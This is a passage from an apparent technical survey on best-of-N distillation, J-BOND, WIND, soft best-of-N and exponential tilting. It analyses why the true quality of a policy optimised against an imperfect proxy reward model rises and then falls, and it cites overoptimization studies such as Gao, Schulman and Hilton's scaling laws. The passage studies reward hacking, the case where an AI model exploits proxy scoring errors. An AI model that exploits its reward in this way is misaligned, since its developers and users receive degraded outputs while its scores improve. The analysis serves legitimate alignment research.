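The logarithm makes the tilt steepest among the worst replies. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd gains log 2 ≈ 0.69, as much as moving from the median to the top, while moving from the 98th to the 99th gains only 0.01. Best-of-N mostly removes bad replies, and it never multiplies a reply's probability by more than N. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the concave shape and the invariance to rescaling make the method more robust to reward hacking.

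The conjecture is plausible for a reward model that occasionally gives absurdly high scores, since best-of-N uses only the ranking of replies and a score of 1,000 has no more effect than any other top score. But ranking also ignores how far apart the scores are. In the earlier example, where a judge overrates the 1 per cent of replies that are bad, best-of-2 raises their share to 2 per cent whether the judge scores them a whole point or a thousandth of a point above the rest. With a gap of a thousandth of a point, an exponential tilt at η = 1 would barely change their share.

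### Repetition multiplies N

Take the better of two draws from a model that already produces the better of two draws, and the result is the best of four original draws. In general, M exact repetitions of best-of-N give best-of-N^M. The tilt formula leads to the same answer. After one round, the share of the new model's outputs that score no higher than y is F(y)^N, so the log-rank is N times what it was. Adding up the tilts from M rounds gives

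$$(N-1)(1+N+\dots+N^{M-1})=N^M-1$$

With a fixed reward, each round of exponential tilting adds η to the cumulative tilt. Each round of best-of-N distillation instead multiplies the tilt by roughly N, because replies are ranked relative to the latest model. Ten rounds of best-of-2 therefore produce best-of-1024 with two samples per prompt per round. In the overrated-reply example, the share of bad replies is 28 per cent after five rounds and above 99.99 per cent after ten.

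### How far the model moves

If the scores have a continuous distribution, the winner's rank u has density Nu^{N−1}, and the average of −log u is 1/N. So

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}}\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log N+(N-1)\log u\big]=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For ten rounds of best-of-2, equivalent to best-of-1024, the KL divergence formula ln N − (N − 1)/N gives 5.9 nats. Researchers long used this formula as if it were exact for language models. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that it is only an upper bound when the set of outputs is finite. Their simplest counterexample is a fair coin with heads preferred. As N grows, the probability of heads approaches 1 and the divergence from the original coin approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

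The three-reply example has the same ceiling effect.

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent N | Probability of C | Exact KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 1024 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 5.93 |

The formula's error depends on how predictable the output is. Beirami and colleagues show that if no reply has probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With N = 1024 and δ = 10⁻⁹, that is 0.002 nats, so the formula is accurate enough for long free-form text. It fails when the top reply's probability is well above 1/N. In tests on Gemma 9B, for prompts with little variety in the answers, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was loose by the time N reached about 20. Best-of-N's true trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as the curves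 that earlier papers drew with the formula.

When the formula holds, the divergence after M rounds is M log N − 1 + N^{−M}, which soon grows by a constant log N per round. With exponential tilting of a Gaussian reward, the divergence instead grows with the square of the number of rounds. The table compares the two, with the exponential step size chosen so that the divergences match at ten rounds (ηs = 0.34, where s is the standard deviation of the reward).

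| Rounds | KL from π_0, repeated best-of-2 | KL from π_0, fixed-step exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 23.7 |
| 40 | 26.7 | 94.9 |

As divergence grows more slowly, so does the proxy reward. For a Gaussian reward, best-of-1024 gains about 3.25 standard deviations, and an exponential tilt with the same divergence gains 3.44. The two methods follow nearly the same curve of reward against divergence, but at different speeds.

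As with the exponential tilt, adding up the divergences between consecutive models understates the total divergence from π_0. Each exact round of best-of-2 moves the model 0.19 nats from its predecessor, so ten rounds add up to 1.9 nats, a third of the actual total.

### From BOND to J-BOND

Sessa and colleagues train toward the best-of-N distribution in both KL directions. The forward direction is supervised fine-tuning on the winning samples. The reverse direction is a policy gradient with log F(y) as the reward. They estimate F(y) by scoring extra samples from the reference model. They minimise a weighted average of the two KL divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence. On news summarisation with N = 8, an equal weighting reduced both divergences. It also raised log F(y) about as much as the reverse direction alone, while the forward direction alone raised it less.

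They then compared single targets of N = 4, 8 and 16 with repeated best-of-2 and best-of-4, in which the latest model replaced the reference every 1,000 steps. The single-target runs levelled off, sooner for smaller N, while the repeated runs kept improving. At a given divergence from the starting model, though, the repeated runs had essentially the same log-rank as the others, so repetition made large N practical without improving the trade-off between the two.

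J-BOND is the cheaper version that they used on Gemma chat models. Its reference, the anchor, starts as a copy of π_0. For each prompt, a training step does the following:

1. Draw one reply from the model in training and two from the anchor, and score all three.
2. Compute a supervised gradient toward the better of the two anchor replies. This is the forward part.
3. Give the model's own reply a reward of −log 16 ≈ −2.77 if it scores below both anchor replies, and 0 otherwise. Subtract the log-ratio of its probabilities under the model and the anchor, and compute a policy gradient. This is the reverse part.
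4. Add the gradient of an extra KL penalty for leaving the anchor, with an adjustable weight.
5. Update the model with the weighted sum of these gradients.
6. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way toward the model's, for example 2 per cent. The anchor is then an exponential moving average of past models.

The number 16 makes the expected reward equal the true log-rank at the median. A reply of rank F loses to both anchor samples with probability (1 − F)², which is 1/4 at the median, so its expected reward there is −(log 16)/4 = log ½. The match is rough at other ranks. The expected reward never falls below −2.77, whereas the true log-rank has no lower limit, and at the 90th percentile the expected reward is −0.03 while the true log-rank is −0.11. So J-BOND only approximates repeated best-of-2, and it has no distinct rounds because its anchor moves at every step.

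On Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues compared a moving-average anchor with one replaced every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast with both, but divergence from π_0 was markedly lower with the moving average. On Gemma 2B, a faster-moving anchor raised the reward faster, while a heavier extra KL penalty slowed the drift and improved the trade-off between reward and divergence. The penalty works mainly by shrinking the step. In the policy-gradient part alone, the heaviest weight they tried, 2, cuts the tilt toward the best-of-2 target to a fifth. The penalty doesn't limit the total distance from π_0, because it pulls toward an anchor that keeps moving.

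Sessa and colleagues also ran REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for diverging from a fixed π_0. J-BOND's reward kept rising while its divergence grew linearly, and it reached a higher reward at a given divergence than any of the REINFORCE runs. They count it as an advantage that J-BOND doesn't require choosing a penalty strength in advance. But someone then has to decide when to stop training, and these curves show only the proxy reward. The best outside evidence is that Gemma 1.1 7B, which Google trained with J-BOND, beat Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on safety and instruction following. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can infer little about the algorithm from this result.

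### Where the repetition ends

Yang and colleagues describe what repeated best-of-N converges to as an equilibrium of a game between two policies, where neither can gain by changing. Each policy's payoff is the average, over its outputs, of the logarithm of the share of the opponent's outputs that each one matches or beats, minus β times the policy's KL divergence from π_0.

Without mixing, each round simply replaces the model with its best-of-N version. The sequence converges to π_0 restricted to the top-scoring replies and renormalised, which is an equilibrium of the game with β = 0. The mixed version instead takes a weighted geometric average of three distributions:

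$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\big(\pi_t^{(N)}\big)^{\alpha_1}\,\pi_t^{\alpha_2}\,\pi_0^{1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2}$$

$$\alpha_1=\frac{\eta}{(1+\beta\eta)(N-1)},\qquad \alpha_2=\frac{N-1-\eta}{(1+\beta\eta)(N-1)}$$

Here π_t^{(N)} is the best-of-N version of π_t. The first two weights add up to 1/(1 + βη), so the starting model π_0 has weight βη/(1 + βη). With N = 2, η = 1 and β = 0.1, the weights are 0.91 on the best-of-2 version, 0 on the current model and 0.09 on π_0. Yang and colleagues prove that this sequence converges to an equilibrium of the regularised game.

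The word "regularised" promises more than the mixing delivers for long texts. Suppose scores are effectively continuous and π_t is the best-of-N_t version of π_0. Substituting into the update gives another best-of-N distribution, with

$$N_{t+1}=\frac{(1+\eta)N_t+\beta\eta}{1+\beta\eta}$$

With η = 1 and β = 0.1, the equivalent N grows by a factor of about 1.8 per round instead of 2. After ten rounds, the model is equivalent to best-of-439 and is 5.1 nats from the starting model, compared with 5.9 without mixing. N converges to a finite limit only when β exceeds 1. That limit is β/(β − 1), which is 11 for β = 1.1 and 2 for β = 2. Otherwise, N keeps growing until the model produces almost only its top-scoring replies.

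This is consistent with the theorem, because that collapsed policy is also an equilibrium of the regularised game. Against an opponent that always gives a top-scoring reply, any lower-scoring reply has zero probability of winning, so its log win probability is minus infinity, which no finite reduction in KL can offset.

The algorithm that Yang and colleagues recommend, WIND (short for win rate dominance), drops the logarithm. Its update tilts by the win rate w_t(y), the probability that y beats a fresh output of π_t:

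$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta\eta}}\,\pi_0(y)^{\frac{\beta\eta}{1+\beta\eta}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1+\beta\eta}\,w_t(y)\Big)$$

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the anchor can always balance it. For continuous scores, the limit is 1/(2β) + log[β(1 − e^{−1/β})] nats from π_0, or 2.7 nats at β = 0.1.

Yang and colleagues present WIND as an approximation to repeated best-of-N and bound the distance between the limits of the two methods for small β. The bound is informative only when β is far below the probability that π_0 gives to the top-scoring replies, and for long texts that probability is tiny. In their toy test, with 20 prompts and 100 equally likely replies each, the bound at β = 0.01 is about 308, although the distance can never exceed 2. The measured limits were still very close at small β. This result supports the approximation for short lists of replies, but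 the calculation above suggests that the approximation fails for long texts.

For exact WIND updates with η no larger than β, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + βη each round. With η = β = 0.1, halving the guaranteed bound takes 70 rounds. This rate does not apply to mixed best-of-N. A second theorem covers updates fitted to samples and adds two error terms to the bound. One is 2/β times the judge's largest error on any pair of replies, so a single completely misjudged pair adds 20 nats at β = 0.1. The other shrinks with more samples but contains a constant exponential in 1/β. The theorem therefore establishes convergence, but its bound is too large to be useful when the anchor is weak (small β).

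In their language-model experiment, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations, using 20,000 prompts per iteration and a separate preference model as the judge. They compared WIND with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, an earlier method in which the model also competes against its own outputs. The table shows scores after the first and third iterations.

| Method | GSM8k (school mathematics) | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU (knowledge) | MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) |
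|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIND | 75.8 → 77.2 | 78.7 → 79.3 | 65.8 → 65.9 | 7.99 → 8.20 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.1 → 76.1 | 77.7 → 77.4 | 65.7 → 65.8 | 7.86 → 7.78 |
| SPPO | 75.4 → 74.9 | 79.8 → 80.9 | 65.7 → 65.6 | 8.03 → 7.91 |

WIND is the only method that improved on all four, but the differences are small. GSM8k has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of each score is about 1.2 points. WIND's clearer advantage is that it generates data much faster, because it needs only two replies per prompt, while SPPO compares every reply in a larger group with all the others. Three iterations are too few to test how any of these methods behaves in the long run.

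Image generators can enter a similar loop unplanned when people publish the pictures they like best and developers train the next model on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that retraining only on the chosen samples drives the expected reward to its maximum while the reward's variance collapses. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the convergence result to curators with differing tastes, provided the first model gives the top-reward set positive probability. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that with noisy or malicious curators, the reward still reaches its maximum in some cases but can oscillate below it in others.

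These papers also study adding real or reference data to each round's training set. This is an ordinary average of distributions, unlike the geometric one above, and it guarantees that the original outputs keep some share, though that share can be small. Suppose a tenth of each round's data comes from π_0 and the rest from best-of-2 on the latest model. If F_∞ is the limiting model's rank function, then F_∞ = 0.9F_∞² + 0.1F. Just below the top score, the stable solution is 1/9, so about 89 per cent of the outputs end up at the very top of the score range.

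Another option is to stop distilling and keep best-of-N at deployment. Chow and colleagues, whose method Dai and Du describe, train the model so that the winner of N draws is good. Only one draw in N has to succeed, so the model can stay diverse. Their training reward can also differ from the score used to pick the winner, which lets training compensate for some of that score's errors.

### Soft best-of-N and the exponential tilt

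Soft best-of-N connects this method to the exponential tilt. It draws N replies and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(ηr(y_i)). A very large η gives ordinary best-of-N, and η = 0 gives π_0 back. As N grows with η fixed, the chosen reply's distribution approaches the exact tilt q. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining error. For rewards between 0 and 1,

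$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{soft}})\le\frac1N\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)$$

The paper writes λ for 1/η. It also proves that no better rate than 1/N is possible in general.

The result applies to the weighted fit from the first section, which normalises its weights within each batch. On average, that fit maximises the log-probability of soft best-of-N outputs, so its target is the soft best-of-N distribution rather than q_t. With 16 samples per prompt and η = 0.63, the step size recommended earlier for 100 rounds, the bound on the discrepancy between the two is 0.006 nats per round.

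A single step with N samples keeps the error below ε nats if its tilt η is at most log(1 + 4Nε). For ε = 0.1, this allows a tilt of 2.0 with 16 samples and 6.0 with 1,024. Guaranteeing the same error for the cumulative tilt of 63 in one step would take more than 10²⁷ samples. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though some limit of this kind is unavoidable because a set of N samples can't raise any reply's probability more than N-fold. Repeating small steps avoids this limit because each round draws its samples from the model already tilted by earlier rounds.

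Ordinary best-of-N has no equivalent of η to adjust, and it can miss the best trade-off between reward and divergence. In a three-reply example from the same paper, the replies have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-N stays visibly below the optimal curve until N is about 50, while soft best-of-N comes close to it at every N. Beirami and colleagues found ordinary best-of-N almost optimal in their own three-reply example. The two results are compatible because Beirami and colleagues measured success by win rate, which depends only on how the replies rank and so would not reflect how much better the rare third reply is in the first example.

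Several later methods vary the selection step. Khalaf and colleagues draw a Poisson-distributed number of replies and keep the best, which makes the tilt roughly exponential in the rank rather than in its logarithm. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) applies soft selection to individual reasoning steps. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a variant that adds the reference model's log-likelihood to the reward before choosing, so unlikely replies need higher rewards to be chosen.

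Whether samples are weighted by rank or by an exponential of their reward may matter less than the quality of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on different numbers of human-style comparisons and measured how much best-of-N could raise a gold reward before further selection stopped helping. The peak gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The gain followed the same law when an exponential tilt of the same kind of samples replaced best-of-N.

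## Why true quality rises and then falls

As the tilt increases, the average proxy reward changes at a rate equal to the proxy reward's variance, which is never negative, so the average never falls. The average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards. That covariance can become negative, and more tilt then makes the outputs worse.

### The covariance identity

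As the cumulative tilt λ grows, the log-probability of a reply y changes at the rate r(y) − E_λ[r]. Multiplying this rate by π_λ(y)V(y) and summing over replies gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[V]=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[Vr]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[V]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(V,r)$$

The expected true reward V changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance of V and the proxy reward r over the model's current outputs. True reward therefore rises as long as the higher-scoring outputs among these tend to be better. Setting V = r gives the growth law for the proxy. The gain over a whole round is this covariance integrated from λ to λ + η.

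Dividing one growth law by the other gives the true reward gained per unit of proxy reward:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[V]}{d\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(V,r)}{\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)}$$

This is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts V from r on current outputs. In *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2026) prove the same ratio for a model's next-token distribution. They tilt that distribution toward tokens that feedback on an earlier attempt makes more likely. They also extend the KL penalty to a family indexed by α, where α = 1 gives KL. The covariance and variance in the ratio are then taken under a distribution proportional to π^(2−α), so when α is below 1, scoring errors on unlikely tokens matter less than under KL. In their coding and mathematics tests, α = 0 had the best average accuracy in all eight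 settings. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, one prompting method solved 43.6 per cent of problems without a tilt, 45.9 with the exponential tilt and 47.0 with α = 0.

The covariance is the correlation between V and r multiplied by their standard deviations, all measured under π_λ. Developers usually check a reward model on outputs from an existing model, so they measure the correlation under π_0 or a similar distribution. A high correlation there guarantees that true quality rises at first, but not that it keeps rising, because the later slopes depend on outputs that may have been too rare to appear in the test.

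With many prompts, the slope is the average of the covariances within each prompt, so correlation between prompts doesn't affect it. A reward model that scores easy prompts high and hard prompts low can look accurate on pooled data but be useless for choosing between two replies to the same prompt.

If the proxy is r = V + e, where e is the error, the slope is Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(V, e). An error that is the same for every reply therefore does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to show that an imperfect proxy need not cause a downturn. Errors that are independent of V under π_0 don't cause one either. The weight exp(λr) factors into exp(λV) and exp(λe), so V and e stay independent under every π_λ and the slope is Var_λ(V). (This requires a finite Z(λ), which heavy error tails can rule out.) The true reward falls only if worse replies among current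 outputs tend to have larger errors, by enough to outweigh the variance of V.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. A is mediocre and common, B is good, and C is a rare bad output that the reward model scores highest.

| Output | Starting probability | Proxy reward r | True reward V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 2 | −1 |

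Under π_0, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.95. Given two different outputs drawn at random, the reward model scores the better one higher 98.9 per cent of the time, a rate few real reward models reach.

With x = e^λ, the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by 1, x and x², so

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[V]=\frac{0.099x-0.001x^2}{0.900+0.099x+0.001x^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 9.09x − 450 = 0. The positive root is x = 17.1, so the turning point is at λ = 2.84. The expected true reward crosses zero when B and C are equally likely, at x = 99 (λ = 4.60).

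| λ | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.229 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.222 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.401 | 0.169 |
| 2.84 | 0.311 | 0.587 | 0.102 | 0.79 | 0.485 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 1.22 | 0.261 | −0.380 |
| 4.60 | 0.044 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 1.43 | 0 | −0.478 |
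| 6 | 0.004 | 0.196 | 0.799 | 1.79 | −0.603 | −0.320 |

At first the tilt mainly replaces A with B, which is an improvement. Once A is no longer the usual output, the tilt mainly replaces B with C. The true reward tends to −1 as λ grows, but the proxy reward rises throughout, so the change can't be detected from the proxy reward alone.

The turning point comes early in a run that uses the step size recommended by the regret bounds. The recommended step sizes in the table are for proxy rewards between 0 and 1. The rewards here span a range of 2, so the turning point corresponds to a total tilt of 5.7 on the table's scale. A 25-round run at the recommended step size of 1.26 would pass that point in the fifth round and finish at a total tilt of 32.

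Lowering C's starting probability from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the peak to 0.97 but moves the turning point only from 2.84 to 6.50. The odds of C against B grow exponentially in λ, so the delay grows with the logarithm of C's rarity.

### How many times can it turn?

Khalaf and colleagues offer a general theorem about the shape of the curve. They consider a family of distributions over proxy scores x, indexed by an optimisation strength θ. Raising θ must shift probability toward higher scores in a strict sense (the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with x), and the score function ψ, the derivative of the log-density with respect to θ, must be continuous and strictly increasing in x. Then, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, their Theorem 1 states that the expected true reward is either monotone in θ or has exactly one interior extremum. That leaves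 four regimes:

- monotonic improvement
- reward hacking, in which true reward rises and then falls
- "reward grokking", in which it falls and then rises
- immediate decline.

The exponential tilt satisfies the conditions, with θ = λ and ψ = r − E_λ[r]. It is a one-parameter exponential family, which the paper lists as an example.

As stated, the theorem is too strong. Take proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, starting probabilities proportional to exp(−3x²), and true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1. Every condition holds, but the expected true reward turns twice:

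| λ | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 0.09 |
| 18 | 2.95 | 0.95 |

Each higher score is initially so much rarer than the one below it that the tilted model concentrates on one score at a time. The expected true reward then roughly follows V from score to score, whatever shape V has. Such a V could arise if a reward model ranked padded answers above plain good ones but still gave its very highest scores to excellent ones.

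The error is in the last step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues write the slope of the curve as the integral of V(x)ψ(x, θ) against the density, and observe that this product changes sign only once in x. They then apply Karlin's theorem that integrating a function against a suitable family of densities cannot add sign changes. But the theorem requires the function to be the same at every θ, and here it contains ψ, which changes with θ. For the tilt, ψ changes sign at the current average score.

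The theorem still fails when restricted to best-of-N with uniformly distributed scores, the setting the paper mostly uses. Suppose V is 0 for the bottom half of outputs by proxy score, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th percentile, and 1 above that. The expected true reward of best-of-N then rises from 0.49 at N = 1 to 0.92 at N = 8, falls to 0.10 at N = 1,000, and rises again to almost 1 at N = 100,000.

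### A condition that guarantees a single peak

A correct version of the argument needs an assumption about how true reward varies with the score. Tilting doesn't change the relative odds of two replies with equal scores, so the average true reward of replies with score x stays the same. This average, m(x), is the calibration curve. Tilting changes only how often each score occurs, so the expected true reward is E_λ[V] = E_λ[m(r)].

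If m is single-peaked, meaning that it rises up to some score and falls after it (or only rises, or only falls), then the expected true reward has at most one turning point, and that turning point is a maximum. The proof is short. Let g = m(r) − E_λ[m(r)]. Differentiating the covariance gives the curvature of the expected true reward:

$$\frac{d^2}{d\lambda^2}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[V]=\mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[g\,(r-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r])^2\big]$$

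Consider any λ at which the covariance is zero. There, g must be positive for scores between some a and b and negative outside, because a g that changed sign only once would have a non-zero covariance with r. The product g(r − a)(r − b) is therefore never positive. Since E_λ[g] and E_λ[gr] are both zero at this λ, the curvature E_λ[gr²] equals E_λ[g(r − a)(r − b)], which is negative. Every stationary point is therefore a maximum, and there is at most one because two maxima would need a minimum between them.

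With finitely many scores, the two highest dominate as λ grows, so the true reward eventually falls if m is lower at the top score than at the one below it. The sign of the covariance under π_0 determines whether the true reward rises or falls at first. If that covariance is positive and m is single-peaked with a drop at the top score, the true reward rises and then falls. The three-output example, where m is 0, 1, −1, meets both conditions.

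Khalaf and colleagues assign regimes by the slope of V at the lowest and highest scores. The slope at the top determines the eventual direction of true reward, but the slope at the bottom doesn't determine its initial direction. Suppose scores are uniform, and V climbs from 0 to 1 over the worst tenth of outputs and then declines steadily to 0 at the best. Their table classifies this case as reward hacking, with an initial improvement, but best-of-2 already lowers the expected true reward from 0.50 to 0.37. This happens because selection starts from π_0, not from the very worst outputs, where the slope at the bottom would matter.

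### The shape theorem for best-of-N

Best-of-N depends only on ranks, so its calibration curve is Q(u), the average true reward of outputs at quantile u of the proxy score. The winner of N draws has quantile density Nu^(N−1), so its expected true reward is

$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive the value of one more draw:

$$V_{N+1}-V_N=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

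The new draw changes the result only if it beats the current best, and the change is then the difference in Q between their two quantiles. The factor u^N is the probability that the best of the first N draws lies below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new draw lies above u. Their product peaks at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of draw N + 1 depends roughly on how Q changes around the top 1/N of scores.

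Their shape theorem states that the sequence V_1, V_2, … has no more turning points than Q. Averaging over draws can smooth away a turn in the calibration curve but cannot create one. If Q never falls, neither does V_N. If Q is single-peaked, V_N is too, so the first N at which another draw stops helping is the best N overall. In the four-band example, Q rises, falls and rises again, and so does V_N. Exact repetition of best-of-2 corresponds to N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so its true quality also has no more turning points than Q.

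In the three-output example, best-of-N does much better than the exponential tilt. Its expected true reward is 2(0.999)^N − 0.9^N − 1, which peaks at 0.91 when N = 38, compared with 0.485 for the tilt. Repeated best-of-2 reaches 0.90 after five rounds, then falls to 0.20 after nine and −0.28 after ten. The exponential tilt favours C over B as strongly as B over A because the two score gaps are equal. Best-of-N uses only rank, and B is already at the 99.9th percentile, so C has almost no advantage over it until N approaches 1,000. This delays the downturn here, but true reward then falls fast because N doubles every round.

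The single-peak results for both methods apply to one prompt at a time. Averaging over prompts can produce several peaks even if each prompt has only one. Gui and colleagues give the example of an easy group of prompts that peaks early and a hard group that peaks late. The shape theorem still holds for the average, but it uses the averaged Q, which may not be single-peaked.

### The first measured curves

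Most later work copies the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as their gold model, and used it to label 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They kept 10 per cent of these for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by PPO, and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

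The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. With d = √KL(π‖π_0), the curves that fitted best were

$$\text{best-of-}N:\ d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad \text{PPO}:\ d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants (α and β in the paper). The researchers chose the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. That is stronger evidence than a good fit after the fact. The PPO form had no such advance test, and it can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

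The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and its gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its gain falls to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. In terms of KL divergence, the gain reaches zero at 4 times the divergence at the peak for best-of-N and about 7.4 times for PPO.

For iterated distillation, the square root has a simple meaning. If proxy rewards under π_0 are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the divergence after T exact rounds is λ²s²/2, so

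$$d=\frac{\lambda s}{\sqrt2}=\frac{\eta s}{\sqrt2}\,T$$

The horizontal axis of these plots is then proportional to the number of rounds. PPO is not exact tilting, but Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, its KL divergence also grew roughly as the square of the number of steps.

The covariance identity suggests where the two constants come from. Centre the Gaussian scores at zero and let the calibration curve be a parabola, m(r) = pr − qr². The tilt shifts the average score to λs² and leaves the variance alone, so the expected true reward changes by pλs² − qλ²s⁴. In terms of d, the gain is

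$$d\,\big(\sqrt2\,p\,s-2\,q\,s^2\,d\big)$$

This is the best-of-N form with a = √2ps and b = 2qs². The constant a measures how strongly quality rises with the score among ordinary outputs, and b measures how sharply the relation bends. Quality peaks when the average proxy score reaches the top of the parabola. Quality declines more gently under PPO, so at least one of the assumptions of a parabola, Gaussian scores and an exact tilt fails there.

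Gao and colleagues reach a similar interpretation with a different argument. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, but more slowly. They therefore attribute most of the downturn to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

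Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and in the PPO runs a single value of a fit all of them. The gold scores of the policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger policy started higher and gained less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt can move up and down. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, and best-of-30,000 picked a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score also misses some failures, because it comes from a reward model too. The experiment does not measure how far optimisation exploits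 errors that the gold and proxy models share.

### Replications and revisions

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They reproduced the rise and fall qualitatively. The policy also overoptimised against single reward models when 25 per cent of the comparisons were mislabelled to imitate disagreement among human raters.

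Khalaf and colleagues reused 800 of the prompts from this work, with 12,600 scored responses to each. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. The same pipeline can produce different results depending on the proxy. With some proxies, true quality followed the usual rise and fall, and the team's HedgeTune algorithm locates the peak. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best policy was the unmodified starting model.

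Quality can fall even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train directly on preference pairs, and measures quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The PPO curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, the best-of-N form, did about as well. The evidence that quality rises and then falls with √KL is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a particular formula.

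Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. It models a prompt's possible replies as independent Gaussian gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and proves that no policy within K nats of the starting model, using M comparisons, can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

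where p is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum explains the initial √KL growth. The second caps the gain however far the policy moves, though a cap by itself implies a plateau and not a fall.

The experiment behind the √log M growth described earlier used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The fit had an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, but for the smallest proxy a line in log M fitted equally well, so the theory supports the square root more than the data do. Either way, extra comparisons bring slowly diminishing returns, since a 500-fold increase raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The experiment applied the exponential tilt by reweighting 8,192 stored samples per prompt, so the result covers the ideal update and not the errors of training a model toward it.

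KL divergence, the horizontal axis, is harder to measure in real training than in a reweighting experiment. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tracks the gold ratings of a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against five sizes of reward model, all of which write out their judgements. The recorded KL divergence sometimes decreases from one checkpoint to the next, so curves plotted against it double back. The paper presents those plots as descriptive only and does not claim that quality improves at every step or with every reward-model size.

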